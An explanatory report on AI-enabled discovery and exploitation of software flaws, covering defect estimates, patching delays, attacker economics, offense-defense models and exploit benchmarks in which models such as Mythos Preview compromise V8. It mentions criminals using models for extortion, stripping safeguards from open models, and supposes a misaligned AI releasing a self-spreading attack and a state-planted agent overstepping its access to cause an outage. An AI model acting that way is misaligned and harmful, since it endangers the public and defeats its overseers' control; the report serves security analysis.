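# Software vulnerabilities and AI-enabled cyberattacks on vehicles, aircraft, phones and social platforms

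## How a software flaw becomes an attack

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone break the security rules of the system it runs on, for example by reading another person's messages or issuing commands reserved for the owner. Cars, aircraft, phones and social platforms all run on large programs, which contain such flaws. For decades, finding them took skilled people weeks of work. AI systems now do much of that work, which has strengthened an old worry that attackers could break into cars, aircraft and phones faster than anyone can repair them.

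The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue is the standard public list of disclosed vulnerabilities. Each entry has its own identifier, and specialists call the entry, and loosely the flaw itself, "a CVE". The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit, harming the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the product. An exploit is a program or input that uses a vulnerability to give an attacker something they should not have.

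### Why large programs contain flaws

All software contains mistakes, and most of them never matter. *The Coming AI Hackers* (Belfer Center, 2021), by the security writer Bruce Schneier, estimates that a modern application has hundreds if not thousands, nearly all so obscure that ordinary users never encounter them. An attacker can deliberately trigger a minority of them and profit from it. Larger programs have more mistakes of both kinds, partly because their parts interact in ways that nobody planned.

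A crude estimate of the number of vulnerabilities in a program is its number of lines of code, times the rate of defects per line, times the share of defects that matter for security. In *Software Assurance Measurement*, Woody and Ellison (2017) cite an American average of 6,000 defects per million lines, with 600 to 1,000 for very good work, and estimate from their own research that 5% of defects are vulnerabilities. Porsche says a modern car has 100 million lines of code. A car of average quality would therefore have 100 × 6,000 = 600,000 defects, of which 5%, or 30,000, would be vulnerabilities.

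The same calculation works for other systems. Schneier gives about 50 million lines for Windows 10, and Linux Pro Magazine's *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2* (2026) gives the count for the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. For the Boeing 787, Porsche gives 14 million lines and IEEE Spectrum's *This Car Runs on Code* gives 6.5 million.

| System | Million lines | Vulnerabilities at average quality | Vulnerabilities at very good quality |
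|---|---|---|---|
| Modern car | 100 | 30,000 | 3,000–5,000 |
| Windows 10 | 50 | 15,000 | 1,500–2,500 |
| Linux kernel 7.2 | 43 | 12,900 | 1,290–2,150 |
| Boeing 787 (Porsche) | 14 | 4,200 | 420–700 |
| Boeing 787 (IEEE Spectrum) | 6.5 | 1,950 | 195–325 |

These numbers deserve very little trust, partly because the line counts are unreliable. The two 787 figures differ by a factor of two, presumably because they include different systems. The figure of 100 million lines for a car already appeared in the IEEE Spectrum article, which came out before the 787 entered service. *Synopsys Bold Prediction* (De Schutter and Serughetti, 2025), a post by a company that sells tools to car makers, gives 300 million.

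The defect rate is worse, because it depends on when someone counts. *Algorithm-driven Development* (2026) follows one project of 22,444 lines in which testers found 110 defects before release, or 4.90 per thousand lines. After release, users reported two, or 0.089 per thousand. The first figure is close to the 6,000 per million that Woody and Ellison cite. Put the second into the sum instead and the car has about 450 vulnerabilities. (Two defects are a thin basis for a rate, and defects that users report are only some of those that exist.)

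The programming language also affects how many vulnerabilities a program has. Many of the most dangerous are memory-safety flaws, which let a program read or write parts of the computer's memory it should not touch. The older languages C and C++ leave programmers to avoid these mistakes themselves, while Rust, a newer language, prevents most of them automatically. In *Rust in Android*, Vander Stoep (2025) reports about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines of C and C++ code in Android, Google's phone operating system, against 0.2 per million lines of Rust. The Rust figure is based on a single flaw in about five million lines. A car with 100 million lines of code would have 100,000 such vulnerabilities at the C and C++ density.

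The rate of possible security issues flagged in code varies even within one company. *Static Security Vulnerability Scanning of Proprietary and Open-Source Software* (2025) describes an automated scan of 2.9 million lines, covering three applications and the code they share. The scanner flagged an average of one possible issue per 583 lines, with rates ranging from one per 257 lines to one per 2,825.

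Estimates of the number of flaws in the same car range from a few hundred to a hundred thousand, so they can't be used to judge whether one model is safer than another. They do make it very hard to believe that a car has none. The estimates also include flaws that no outsider can reach. Which flaws an attacker can use depends on the attack surface, meaning all the points where an outsider can send data to the system, such as a phone's messaging app, a car's Bluetooth radio or a website's login page.

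### From first mistake to installed fix

A vulnerability begins when a programmer makes a mistake, or when a company builds someone else's mistaken code into its own product. It then usually goes unnoticed. *Vulnerability Abundance*, a 2026 paper on whether the supply of flaws ever runs out, reviews Ozment and Schechter's study of the OpenBSD operating system over seven and a half years, in which half of the flaws went unreported for at least 2.6 years. Reports of flaws in the original code became less frequent over time, so searching helps. But new code kept adding flaws, and an earlier study by Eric Rescorla of web-server software found no decline in the rate of reports.

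A criminal or intelligence service that finds the flaw may keep it secret. While the software's vendor does not know about it, the flaw is called a zero-day, and no fix exists. An independent researcher is more likely to report it, often for money. Large vendors run bug bounties, which pay for each valid report, and Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, counts about 7,200 outside people and teams credited with at least one vulnerability in 2024. Some researchers used to publish flaws immediately, and a few still do, sometimes without telling the vendor. According to *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), the usual practice now is coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the vendor privately and withholds the details for a fixed period while the vendor prepares a fix. Vander Stoep calls 90 days the industry standard.

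Attackers can exploit a flaw at any point after its discovery, but most are never exploited. Before the large American firms in Mosk's study had access to an advanced AI model for finding flaws, attackers exploited about 1.4% of their vulnerabilities within a month of disclosure. Several organizations keep lists of known exploited vulnerabilities, which are flaws with evidence of use in a real attack. CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, keeps the best-known list. The worst cases are flaws that become public because someone caught attackers using them. Mosk cites a finding that these flaws stay unpatched for a median of 9 days after detection and a mean of 34, so a few must stay unpatched for a very long time.

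The maker fixes a vulnerability with a patch, a software change that removes it. The patch is usually ready before the public hears of the problem. *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) traced 312 vulnerabilities and found that the fix came first in 86% of cases and the disclosure first in 6%. Disclosure before a fix can do harm because it informs attackers as well as users. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) looked at Maven, the main public store of reusable Java code, and found 106 vulnerabilities whose fixed version came out only after public disclosure. In some of these cases, the programmers had already written the repair but had not released a version containing it. Projects that depended on the code waited weeks to months for a fixed version.

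After a patch is released, attackers can still exploit the flaw on any machine that has not installed it. Such a flaw is called an n-day, meaning that it is already public and usually has a fix. Mosk cautions that vendors' records do not show when users installed patches. The Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI* lists some reasons patches may go uninstalled. The people in charge of security may have forgotten that the machine exists, or its maker may have gone out of business. Regulators may require fresh approval, as with medical devices, and an update to one program can force updates to several others, each of which needs testing. The time between the appearance of a working exploit and the installation of the fix is called the exposure window, and much of the dispute over AI concerns its length.

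### Crashes, control and chains

Vulnerabilities differ greatly in their value to an attacker. Under the CVE rules, a flaw's security impact can be an increase in an attacker's access or a decrease in a system's availability. A flaw that only crashes a program reduces availability. The crash can be serious if the program was doing something urgent, but the attacker gains only the interruption. A flaw that increases access may let the attacker run their own program on someone else's machine over a network, which is called remote code execution. Flaws that leak information fall between the two. Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, let outsiders read pieces of a server's memory because the program did not check the length of a request. Those pieces could contain secrets, but the flaw did not give outsiders control of the server.

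Defences around the code often determine whether a flaw lets an attacker take control of a program or only crashes it. Google's engineers found a memory-safety flaw in an image-handling component of Android shortly before release. On phones with Android's hardened memory allocator, which assigns memory to programs, an attempt to exploit the flaw would have reached memory deliberately made off limits, and the program would have crashed. A crash of this kind helped the engineers notice the flaw.

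Defences like these often force attackers on modern systems to use an exploit chain, a sequence of exploits, because no single flaw gives them the control they want. A web browser, for example, handles untrusted pages inside a sandbox, a compartment with very few permissions. An attacker who takes over the part that displays a page still cannot read the owner's files without a second flaw, this one in the sandbox itself, and perhaps a third in the operating system.

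Suppose an attack needs a usable flaw at each of three layers, and the attacker has an even chance of finding one at each. If the layers are independent, the attack succeeds one time in eight. If the chance at each layer falls to one in ten, it succeeds one time in a thousand. Vander Stoep makes the same point from the defender's side, arguing that when flaws are plentiful, attackers can link them to get past otherwise sound defences, so reducing their number strengthens every layer at once. Real layers are not fully independent, since one team may have written two of them in the same style, so the true gain is smaller than this arithmetic implies.

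### Ways in that need no software flaw

Many well-known hacks used no software flaw, and others used one only for the first step. In 2017 attackers got into the credit-reporting company Equifax through a flaw in a software package called Apache Struts. They then found usernames and passwords that let them reach further systems and take personal data on 147 million people. It also emerged that year that anyone on the internet could open another sensitive Equifax application by typing "admin" as both username and password, which patching Struts would not have prevented.

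Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches between October 2024 and November 2025. Software vulnerabilities were the most common entry point, at 31%, up from 20% a year earlier according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. Phishing, the use of deceptive messages, accounted for 16%, stolen credentials for 13%, and pretexting, in which the attacker wins someone's trust with an invented story, for 6%. Together those three come to 35%, slightly more than software flaws. Counting every stage of an attack, attackers abused credentials in 39% of breaches, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR*.

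Verizon's proportions exclude breaches caused by staff errors or by employees misusing their access. The share of breaches caused by insiders, whether by mistake or through malice, varies by industry, from 22% in education to 5% in manufacturing.

These are breaches of organisations, mostly through office networks and web servers. They are weak evidence about cars or aircraft, and the period they cover ends before the strongest AI models for finding flaws arrived in 2026. Even so, they show a limit to what better software alone can achieve. Participants at a meeting broadly agreed that criminals and state-backed groups still relied on phishing, stolen credentials and already known vulnerabilities because these methods work and pay, according to findings the Federation of American Scientists published in January (FAS, 2026).

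### The argument in five premises

The case for alarm appears in many places, rarely with all its steps in view. Written out, it runs as follows.

1. Complex software contains exploitable flaws.
2. AI systems can find these flaws, and write working exploits for them, cheaply.
3. Important systems run such software, and attackers can reach it.
4. Fixes arrive too late to protect the machines at risk.
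5. The resulting harm would exceed today's losses from cyberattacks.

The first of the five premises is the safest, since even the lowest version of the car estimate supports it. The second was speculative a few years ago. *Cybersecurity risks from frontier AI models*, by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, still describes AI that hacks better than the best humans as a future development. By July 2026, Rescorla had written in a working draft (ekr, 2026) that AI models were already very effective at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and that the situation favoured attackers for the time being. Others see the same developments as good news for defenders, or doubt that software flaws are what limits harm.

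PauseAI also defends the fourth premise by arguing that writing, releasing and installing a patch takes far longer than attacking, and that attackers need to find only one vulnerability while defenders need to find them all. The second argument is weaker for systems with layered defences, because an attacker needs a flaw at every layer and a defender can stop the attack by closing any one of them.

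The third premise combines two claims, that cars and aircraft run a great deal of software and that an outsider can send data to the part that matters. The first is beyond dispute, but the second is much stronger, and the number of lines of code is no evidence for it because a car's total includes its entertainment system as well as its brakes. A flaw in the entertainment system endangers the brakes only if a path connects the two. Engineers try to prevent this by segmentation, which means separating a system's parts so that a break-in to one does not reach the rest.

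Past losses may be a poor guide to the fifth. Steve Newman argues in the Center for AI Safety's article that power grids and pipelines have mostly escaped attack because the states able to attack them have held back, and that their own security has played little part. He calls this a "cyberattack overhang". If he is right, AI that gives the same ability to people with less to lose could cause far more harm than past attacks have. If attackers have mainly lacked a way to turn access into money or damage, making flaws easier to obtain will change much less.

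All five premises also have to hold for the same system at the same time. If a phone maker's fixes reach most handsets within days, the fourth premise fails for those phones, no matter how many flaws AI finds in them or how slowly office servers are patched.

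## Three views of what AI changes

Specialists disagree about what happens when AI makes software flaws easy to find. Some expect attackers to benefit, and others expect defenders to. A third group doubts that a shortage of software flaws was ever what held attackers back. Some people move between these views, including Schneier, who has defended parts of all three since October 2025. This is less inconsistent than it sounds, because the answer can differ between programs and between this year and ten years from now.

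### Attackers gain

Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025), in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, wrote that AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks on a computer without a person directing each step, "now rival and sometimes surpass even elite human hackers". Their argument holds even if that was an exaggeration, because an agent helps an attacker if it beats people on any one of speed, scale, scope or sophistication. Even a mediocre agent is useful if it can work on ten thousand targets at once. They expected agents to surpass people on all four measures in time. AI also reduces the skill, money and time that an attack takes, so an average criminal can do what once took an expert.

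They could cite cases from that summer. Ukraine's computer emergency team found Russian malware that used a language model to write its commands as it ran. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that a criminal had used Claude to automate a whole extortion campaign, including decisions about which data to steal and how much money to demand.

Adkins, Evron and Schneier think defenders can no longer assume that they have time to patch once a flaw becomes known, or that withholding the technical details keeps attackers from using it. In September 2025 a research team showed that it could quickly reproduce hundreds of vulnerabilities from public information. The three also suggest that attackers, who once had to look for new vulnerabilities months before a break-in, could do so during one. An intruder stuck at an inner layer of a network could search that layer for a new flaw.

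*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) and PauseAI both argue that attackers need only one flaw. *Superintelligence Strategy* applies this argument to critical infrastructure such as power and water systems, where software can go unpatched for years or decades, unlike the Chrome browser, which is more resilient because it is updated frequently. The earlier estimate for cars shows why people worry about the vulnerabilities that remain after patching. If a car of average quality has 30,000 vulnerabilities and its maker removes 99% of them, 300 remain.

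Layered defences weaken this argument, but AI may also make each layer easier to break through. In the earlier example of three independent layers, if AI tools raised the attacker's chance at each layer from one in ten to one in two, the attack would be 125 times as likely to succeed. Schneier (2026), in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, says that the newest models already link several memory flaws together and write working exploits without human involvement. He was writing about Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and withheld from the public because of its hacking ability.

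### The attacker's profit

The economic version of the argument is the most precise, and it explains which systems the change would hit first. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, use a simple formula for the value of an attack to a criminal who wants money. With a separate term for the attacks that fail, it reads:

profit = (machines reached × value per machine × success rate) − cost of the exploit

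The cost of finding a flaw and building an exploit is largely fixed, because an attacker has to understand a program before breaking it, whether it has a thousand users or a million. Popular programs cost more to attack because more people have already tested them. But Carlini and colleagues point out that while an application with 10,000 users is cheaper to attack than one with 10 million, it is not 1,000 times cheaper.

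If an attack works on 20% of the machines it reaches and earns a criminal $5 from each success, each machine reached is worth $1 on average. All the figures here are invented to show the mechanism.

| | Popular program | Obscure program |
|---|---|---|
| Machines reached | 10,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Income | $10,000,000 | $10,000 |
| Cost of the exploit before AI | $1,000,000 | $50,000 |
| Profit before AI | $9,000,000 | −$40,000 |
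| Cost after a hundredfold fall | $10,000 | $500 |
| Profit after the fall | $9,990,000 | $9,500 |

The popular program was already worth attacking, and the fall in cost raises the profit by only 11%. The obscure program goes from a large loss to a small gain, which the criminal can repeat with other obscure programs. A thousand of them at $9,500 each bring in $9.5 million, nearly as much as the popular one. An exploit for the obscure program needed 50,000 machines to break even before the fall in cost, and needs 500 afterwards.

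Carlini and colleagues tried this on real software in early 2025. They picked 200 extensions for the Chrome browser, each with fewer than 1,000 users, and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the code. The model flagged 54 as vulnerable. The researchers confirmed 19 by hand, three of them serious. Running the model cost $270, or $90 for each serious flaw. The researchers cite an average bounty of $501 for flaws of this type, paid by companies with millions of users. If a flaw exposing a million people is worth $501, one exposing 1,000 people is worth about 50 cents, so the search would have to be about 180 times cheaper to break even. Carlini and colleagues also concluded that the attack was not yet profitable for criminals.

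The gap is less comforting than it looks. Carlini and colleagues note that one small model, GPT-4o mini, was over 100 times cheaper than the original GPT-4 at its launch and did better at picking out passwords in emails. A thief with access to someone's bank account may also make far more than the bounty a maker pays for a report. But the $270 leaves out the researchers' time, and 35 of the 54 reports were false. If checking each report took one hour at $50, the checking would cost $2,700, ten times the model's bill. Carlini and colleagues treat errors as a minor matter, since an attack that fails 10% of the time loses only 10% of its value. That is right for an exploit that sometimes fails on the victim's machine, but someone has to pay to examine a false report before the attack earns anything. This problem shrinks once a model can build and test the exploit itself, since a working exploit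 proves that the flaw is real.

When the researchers reported the flaws, one developer fixed the extension and none of the others replied, which may be the most telling result. Makers of obscure programs could run the same cheap search as attackers, but they have to care enough to do it.

AI can also raise the value of each machine to an attacker. A criminal usually has to choose between putting a lot of work into one rich target and making the same crude attack on everybody. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment, is the second kind. Carlini and colleagues tested whether a model could tailor an attack to each victim, using the published emails of about 150 employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company. One model found over 600 passwords with more than 95% accuracy, while a conventional tool found slightly more than 300 with just under 70%. Another model read each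 employee's correspondence and correctly identified one who was having an affair, which a criminal could use for blackmail. Processing all the emails that way would have cost several thousand dollars, too much for a mass attack at the time.

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that each attempt costs so little that an attacker can fail nearly every time and still profit. In the invented example, attacking the obscure program still makes a profit of $500 when the success rate drops from 20% to 2%. They expect attackers to use neglected software, including the embedded systems inside devices, to get into better-protected networks. They also think the safeguards AI companies build into their models will not stop this, because attackers can run openly published models on their own computers and remove the safeguards. They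 propose that defenders build hacking agents first and keep them inside audited test networks.

Carlini and colleagues apply the formula only to criminals who want money. They expected AI to add little for states, which already have what they need. The formula cannot predict the behaviour of someone who wants to crash a car and does not care what the attack costs.

### AI as the attacker

So far a person chooses the target and the AI system does the work. PauseAI argues that a misaligned AI system, one pursuing goals its makers did not intend, could create and release an attack itself. PauseAI imagines a virus that carries zero-days for every major operating system and spreads through Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and cables. The virus could take over machines to steal data, use their computing power or shut them down. PauseAI's preferred remedy is therefore that nobody train a model that can find zero-days.

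For the claim to hold, an AI system would need more than hacking skill. It would also need a reason to attack, enough access and computing power, and enough time before someone stops it. The reason is the most disputed of these, but it does not have to be malice. Schneier's 2021 essay for the Belfer Center predicted that AI systems would hack on their own, without anyone's malicious intent, because a system given a goal may reach it in a way its designers never meant to allow. In Axios' *The Big One*, Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, describes a state that breaks into the systems behind a country's food or water supply, loses control of an AI agent it has put there, and accidentally causes an outage. This scenario is easier to believe than PauseAI's because it requires only an agent that has too much access and doesn't reliably stop where it should, not a virus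 that infects everything, though the damage would probably be more local.

### Defenders gain

The case for defenders is that a company that writes a program has the source code and the people who understand it, and can search it for flaws before anyone else sees it. If the company finds a flaw before release, it can fix the flaw without racing attackers. Even after release, one repair protects everyone who installs it. Schneier argues in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (2026) that a defender who finds a flaw can patch it and deny it to attackers for good, whereas an attacker who finds one has only a temporary advantage.

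Schneier adds a second reason, which applies for now. A defender needs to find the flaw, but an attacker must also build a working exploit. That extra step is hard for both AI systems and people, so a model of moderate ability helps defenders more. He expects this advantage to shrink as stronger models reach the public.

Anthropic argues that the skill that makes a model dangerous also makes it good at repairing software and writing safer software. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026), announced on 7 April, gave Mythos Preview to a group of large technology companies and more than 40 other organisations so that they could repair their software before similar models spread. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In October it opened its strongest models to more security professionals through a scheme with three levels of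 access.

Anthropic's security researchers wrote in April that language models will eventually help defenders more than attackers, once companies use them to fix flaws before new code ships. Until then, they warned, attackers could have the advantage if AI companies release models carelessly, and the transition "may be tumultuous regardless". Anthropic sells these models, which is a reason to discount its optimism somewhat. Some of its customers are more optimistic. Bobby Holley, chief technology officer of Mozilla's Firefox browser, says in Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." Mozilla shipped 271 fixes for flaws found with Mythos Preview in a single release, more than 20 times its monthly average.

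Anthropic's named launch partners include the phone makers Apple and Google but no maker of cars or aircraft. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), Schneier and David Lie argue that models do best on software like what they were trained on, such as big open-source projects and popular browsers. They expect a model to do worse for an ordinary user on industrial controls, medical devices and older embedded systems. An attacker who knows one of these fields well could make up the difference. Giving the model to the biggest vendors first therefore protects the software that already gets the most attention.

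### When both sides search harder

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) explained why a dangerous period followed by a safer one is plausible. They asked how the number of zero-days an attacker has changes when attackers and defenders both put more effort into finding flaws. AI tools can count as extra effort for both.

Their model is small. A system has N flaws. The attacker spends effort A and the defender effort D, in units that each find one flaw on average. Both sides find flaws at random. A flaw that both find is no use to the attacker, because the defender knows about it. The expected number of zero-days is then:

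expected zero-days = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first part of the formula is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share of flaws the defender has missed. The "min" caps the number of flaws each side can find at the number that exist. The middle column below shows the formula's results for a system with ten flaws and equal effort on both sides. The last column shows the chance that the attacker holds at least one zero-day if each side finds exactly the stated number.

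| Flaws each side finds, out of 10 | Expected zero-days | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 3 | 2.1 | 99.2% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 99.6% |
| 7 | 2.1 | 99.2% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |

At first, more effort on both sides helps the attacker, because an attacker and a defender who each find a few flaws at random seldom find the same ones. Once each side has found about half the flaws, more effort helps the defender, because the attacker's discoveries increasingly overlap with the defender's. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling, and they find the same pattern in land warfare. A wall along half a border is nearly useless because the invader can go around it, so extending it along the whole border far more than doubles its value.

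The expected number of zero-days supports Anthropic's view that things will get worse before they improve. The probability of at least one zero-day is much less encouraging. If an attacker needs only one flaw, defenders who have found nine out of ten are no better off than when they had found one, and they benefit only when they find the last. If an attack requires a chain of flaws, the total number matters more and defenders benefit sooner. The model is therefore more reassuring for systems with more layers of defense.

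Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that nobody adds new flaws during the period, and that discoveries rise in proportion to effort. They report that the pattern holds under reasonable changes to these assumptions. Changing the first assumption favours defenders. If both sides use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws. In the extreme case, a defender who searches first with the same tool could leave the attacker nothing to find. Project Glasswing's head start makes the most sense under this reasoning.

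The model also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, but in 2026 repairs have lagged behind discovery. By 22 May, according to Anthropic's update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, and the bottleneck had moved to verifying, disclosing and patching them. In June, Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none had been patched. Finding flaws faster does little for a defender who cannot repair them. In the ten-flaw system, if each side again finds nine flaws but the defender repairs only three of its nine, the attacker can use 9 × 7/10 = 6.3 flaws on average, seven times as many as before.

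Some defenders will always be slower than others. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* looks at organisations that are late to update their software, which may never reach the point where AI favours defence. Newman, writing for the Center for AI Safety, accepts that an ideal defender would leave no flaws, perhaps with the help of mathematical proofs that the code is correct, but points out that real defenders are far from ideal. Adkins, Evron and Schneier imagine a partial solution in which organisations use AI to find and patch flaws in the programs they buy, without waiting for the vendor. Someone would then have to take responsibility for any patch that breaks the product, and a carmaker would have good reason to object to owners patching its braking software.

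### Flaws are not the limit

The third group questions the assumption, shared by both arguments, that attackers would do much more damage if they had more flaws to use. As Mosk's and Verizon's figures showed, attackers exploit few of the flaws that become public and often get in without using one. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) notes that attackers have more vulnerabilities available than they can exploit. If so, another thousand flaws would be of little use to them.

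AI's effect depends on why that capacity is limited. If attackers lack skilled labour, AI supplies it, and the limit becomes a reason to expect attackers to gain. AI helps less if the hard part comes after the break-in. In the profit formula, a cheaper exploit barely changes the profit on a popular program, because the income from each machine was always the larger item. Ransomware pays because nearly everyone wants their data back and criminals can get ready-made tools for running the attack. Someone who could stop a stranger's car would have to work out how to get paid for it. Carlini and colleagues' experiments are evidence against this group's view, since they show AI doing some of the work after the break-in, such as finding what a particular victim would pay to keep private.

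States have a different reason to hold back. Nakasone told Axios that governments know the United States might respond to a cyberattack outside cyberspace. Kevin Mandia, founder of the security company Mandiant, expects a major attack to hit a few targets or one industry, because it makes no sense to use the best weapons on everything. In their view, strategy limits attackers, and plentiful exploits would not remove that limit, although they would give a potent weapon to groups with less to lose. If AI makes exploits nearly free, Mandia's reason also weakens, because attackers have less need to save them.

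Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, says in the same article that AI "isn't creating entirely new cyber risk" but is scaling existing weaknesses in insecure software and brittle systems. This only partly fits the third group's view, because she also says that AI makes attacks harder to spot, and a familiar risk can do unprecedented damage if it grows tenfold. Her remark is better evidence that the remedy would be the security work organisations already neglect.

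Schneier's criticisms of the claims made for Mythos Preview can look like support for this group too. On 13 April he called the announcement "very much a PR play" and said the security company Aisle had replicated Anthropic's discoveries with older, cheaper public models. He and Lie complained that the public had seen only a "highlight reel". Anthropic had reported that its outside reviewers agreed with the model's severity ratings in 89% of 198 cases, but had not published how often the model raised false alarms. Other researchers had found that models which catch nearly every real flaw also report plausible but nonexistent ones in correct code. *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, an essay on his blog, called the model "a real but incremental step" (2026). By June he was writing that it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

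That last statement goes too far. Schneier himself complained that Anthropic had not released the data, and without the data it is hard to be so sure. A commenter on the April post believed Aisle had told the small models exactly where to look, which is much easier than searching a whole program. The evidence for a real difference is strongest in exploiting flaws, which is a separate skill from finding them. Schneier and Lie themselves report that Mythos Preview turned flaws in Firefox into 181 usable attacks, compared with two for Anthropic's previous best model.

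He was criticising one company's publicity. In the same April post he wrote that everyone panicking about the consequences was right about the problem, even if nobody could predict the timing. If older public models can do much of what Mythos Preview does, withholding that one model is less likely to contain the ability. By May, in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026), he was writing that defenders who use AI will have the advantage in the end. He expects attackers to respond by targeting the people who use the software, loopholes its designers did not foresee, and the defenders' own AI systems, which may be open to manipulation. In his view, defenders can win the contest over software flaws and still face plenty of attacks, many of them helped by AI-generated voices and faces.

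### Where the views part

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that it is probably not very useful to ask whether the balance favours attack or defence. "Balance" can refer to the damage, the difficulty of attacking or the temptation to strike first, and policymakers should push towards defence whatever the answer. This is sensible advice for a government but less helpful to someone who wants to know whether to worry about their car. The disagreement is easier to test when split into four questions, which correspond to the last four of the five premises.

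Almost everyone now accepts that AI finds real software flaws in large numbers. They disagree about how well it finds and exploits flaws in software whose source code is secret, how much human checking its reports need, and whether it can repair flaws as reliably as it finds them. Schneier expects that models will soon be able to work without source code. He is less confident about repairs, because a good patch has to fix the flaw without breaking anything else. If AI stays better at breaking software than at repairing it, attackers will gain an advantage even if defenders have the same tools.

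The case that AI favours defenders depends most heavily on how quickly fixes reach the machines at risk. Some people who make that case are worried. Before Microsoft's September update, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and about 100 other organisations published an open letter warning that the time for patching was shrinking, according to Schneier on Security's *Entries Tagged "vulnerabilities"* (2026). The whole exposure window matters, including the time that customers take to install the patch.

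Schneier counts internet-connected cars among the most vulnerable products because the software in such devices tends to be poor, but this leaves open whether an attacker who breaks in can reach the steering. The profit formula also depends on how many machines an attacker can reach, which may be millions for a flaw in a phone's messaging app and one for a flaw that requires plugging a cable into the car.

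Predictions differ on how large the losses could become. Leon Panetta, a former American defence secretary, told Axios that AI tools will be powerful enough to "paralyze a country". Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, said an attack on an unprecedented scale is assured, perhaps within one to five years. Mandia expects something narrower. People who think software flaws are not the limiting factor would predict that losses will keep following the amount of money criminals can extract, with deception accounting for a large share. A clear rise in losses from software flaws, well beyond the growth in losses from fraud and stolen passwords, would be strong evidence against their view.

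## Can AI find and exploit flaws at scale?

In 2016 DARPA, the American defence department's research agency, held a contest for programs that could find, demonstrate and repair software flaws without human help. Eight years later it set up the AI Cyber Challenge, a similar contest for systems that used language models. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) reports that the teams relied more on conventional tools at first because the models were weak. The models had improved by the finals in August 2025, and the finalists' systems found 18 zero-days in open-source software already in use.

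The number of flaws is a poor measure of danger because attackers exploit only a small share of them. The main tests of 2026 measure how well AI models turn flaws into working exploits. The tests differ in how much help the model gets before it starts, so the headline numbers mean little unless the reader knows what that help was.

### Exploits for known flaws

Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, tested nine models on 41 flaws that Google had already patched in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, Edge and many other programs. For each flaw, the model received a short description, V8's full source code and the patch. The patch helps most because it shows which lines were wrong, so the model doesn't have to find the flaw itself. An attacker is in the same position when a fix for an n-day has been released but some users haven't installed it.

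V8's normal defences stayed on, including its sandbox, which confines a web page's data to one region of memory. Each model had three attempts at each flaw, with up to 300 turns per attempt. A turn was one round of reasoning and one action. Lee and Brumley objected to earlier benchmarks that treated a crash as a success, so they split the work into 16 capabilities in five stages and had a program check each one. For example, to show that an exploit can read protected memory, the model has to return a random number that the program has just hidden there.

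| Stage reached, out of 41 flaws | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| Gained some control inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| Reached memory outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Ran its own code | 18 | 0 | 0 |

All three models could reach the faulty code, but the two public ones almost never got past the sandbox. Lee and Brumley also ran a version in which the test software prompted the models to keep going or to wrap up. Mythos Preview succeeded on 16 flaws in that version. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, a 2026 paper by Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic, reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on 21 different flaws across both versions. GPT-5.5 fully exploited one flaw, when it ran inside OpenAI's own coding software.

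Success here means control of V8, which Cheng and colleagues compare to taking over a browser tab. The browser has its own sandbox around the tab, so a real attacker would need at least one more exploit to take control of the computer.

A run with Mythos Preview cost $204 on average, so three attempts at each of 41 flaws cost about $25,000, or about $1,400 for each of the 18 flaws it exploited. Google pays $10,000 for the first exploit of such a flaw in the version of V8 then in use. Bounties for all 18 would total about seven times the cost of the runs, if no one else had claimed them first. By contrast, Carlini and colleagues' search of browser extensions in early 2025 would have had to cost about 180 times less to break even.

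Some evidence also suggests that the model did more than repeat published exploits. For one of the older flaws, the known exploits worked only some of the time, and Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Lee had privately discussed the approach it used with the author of an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex. Reliability is valuable to criminals because they may get only one attempt before the victim notices.

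### A wider test, with the defences off

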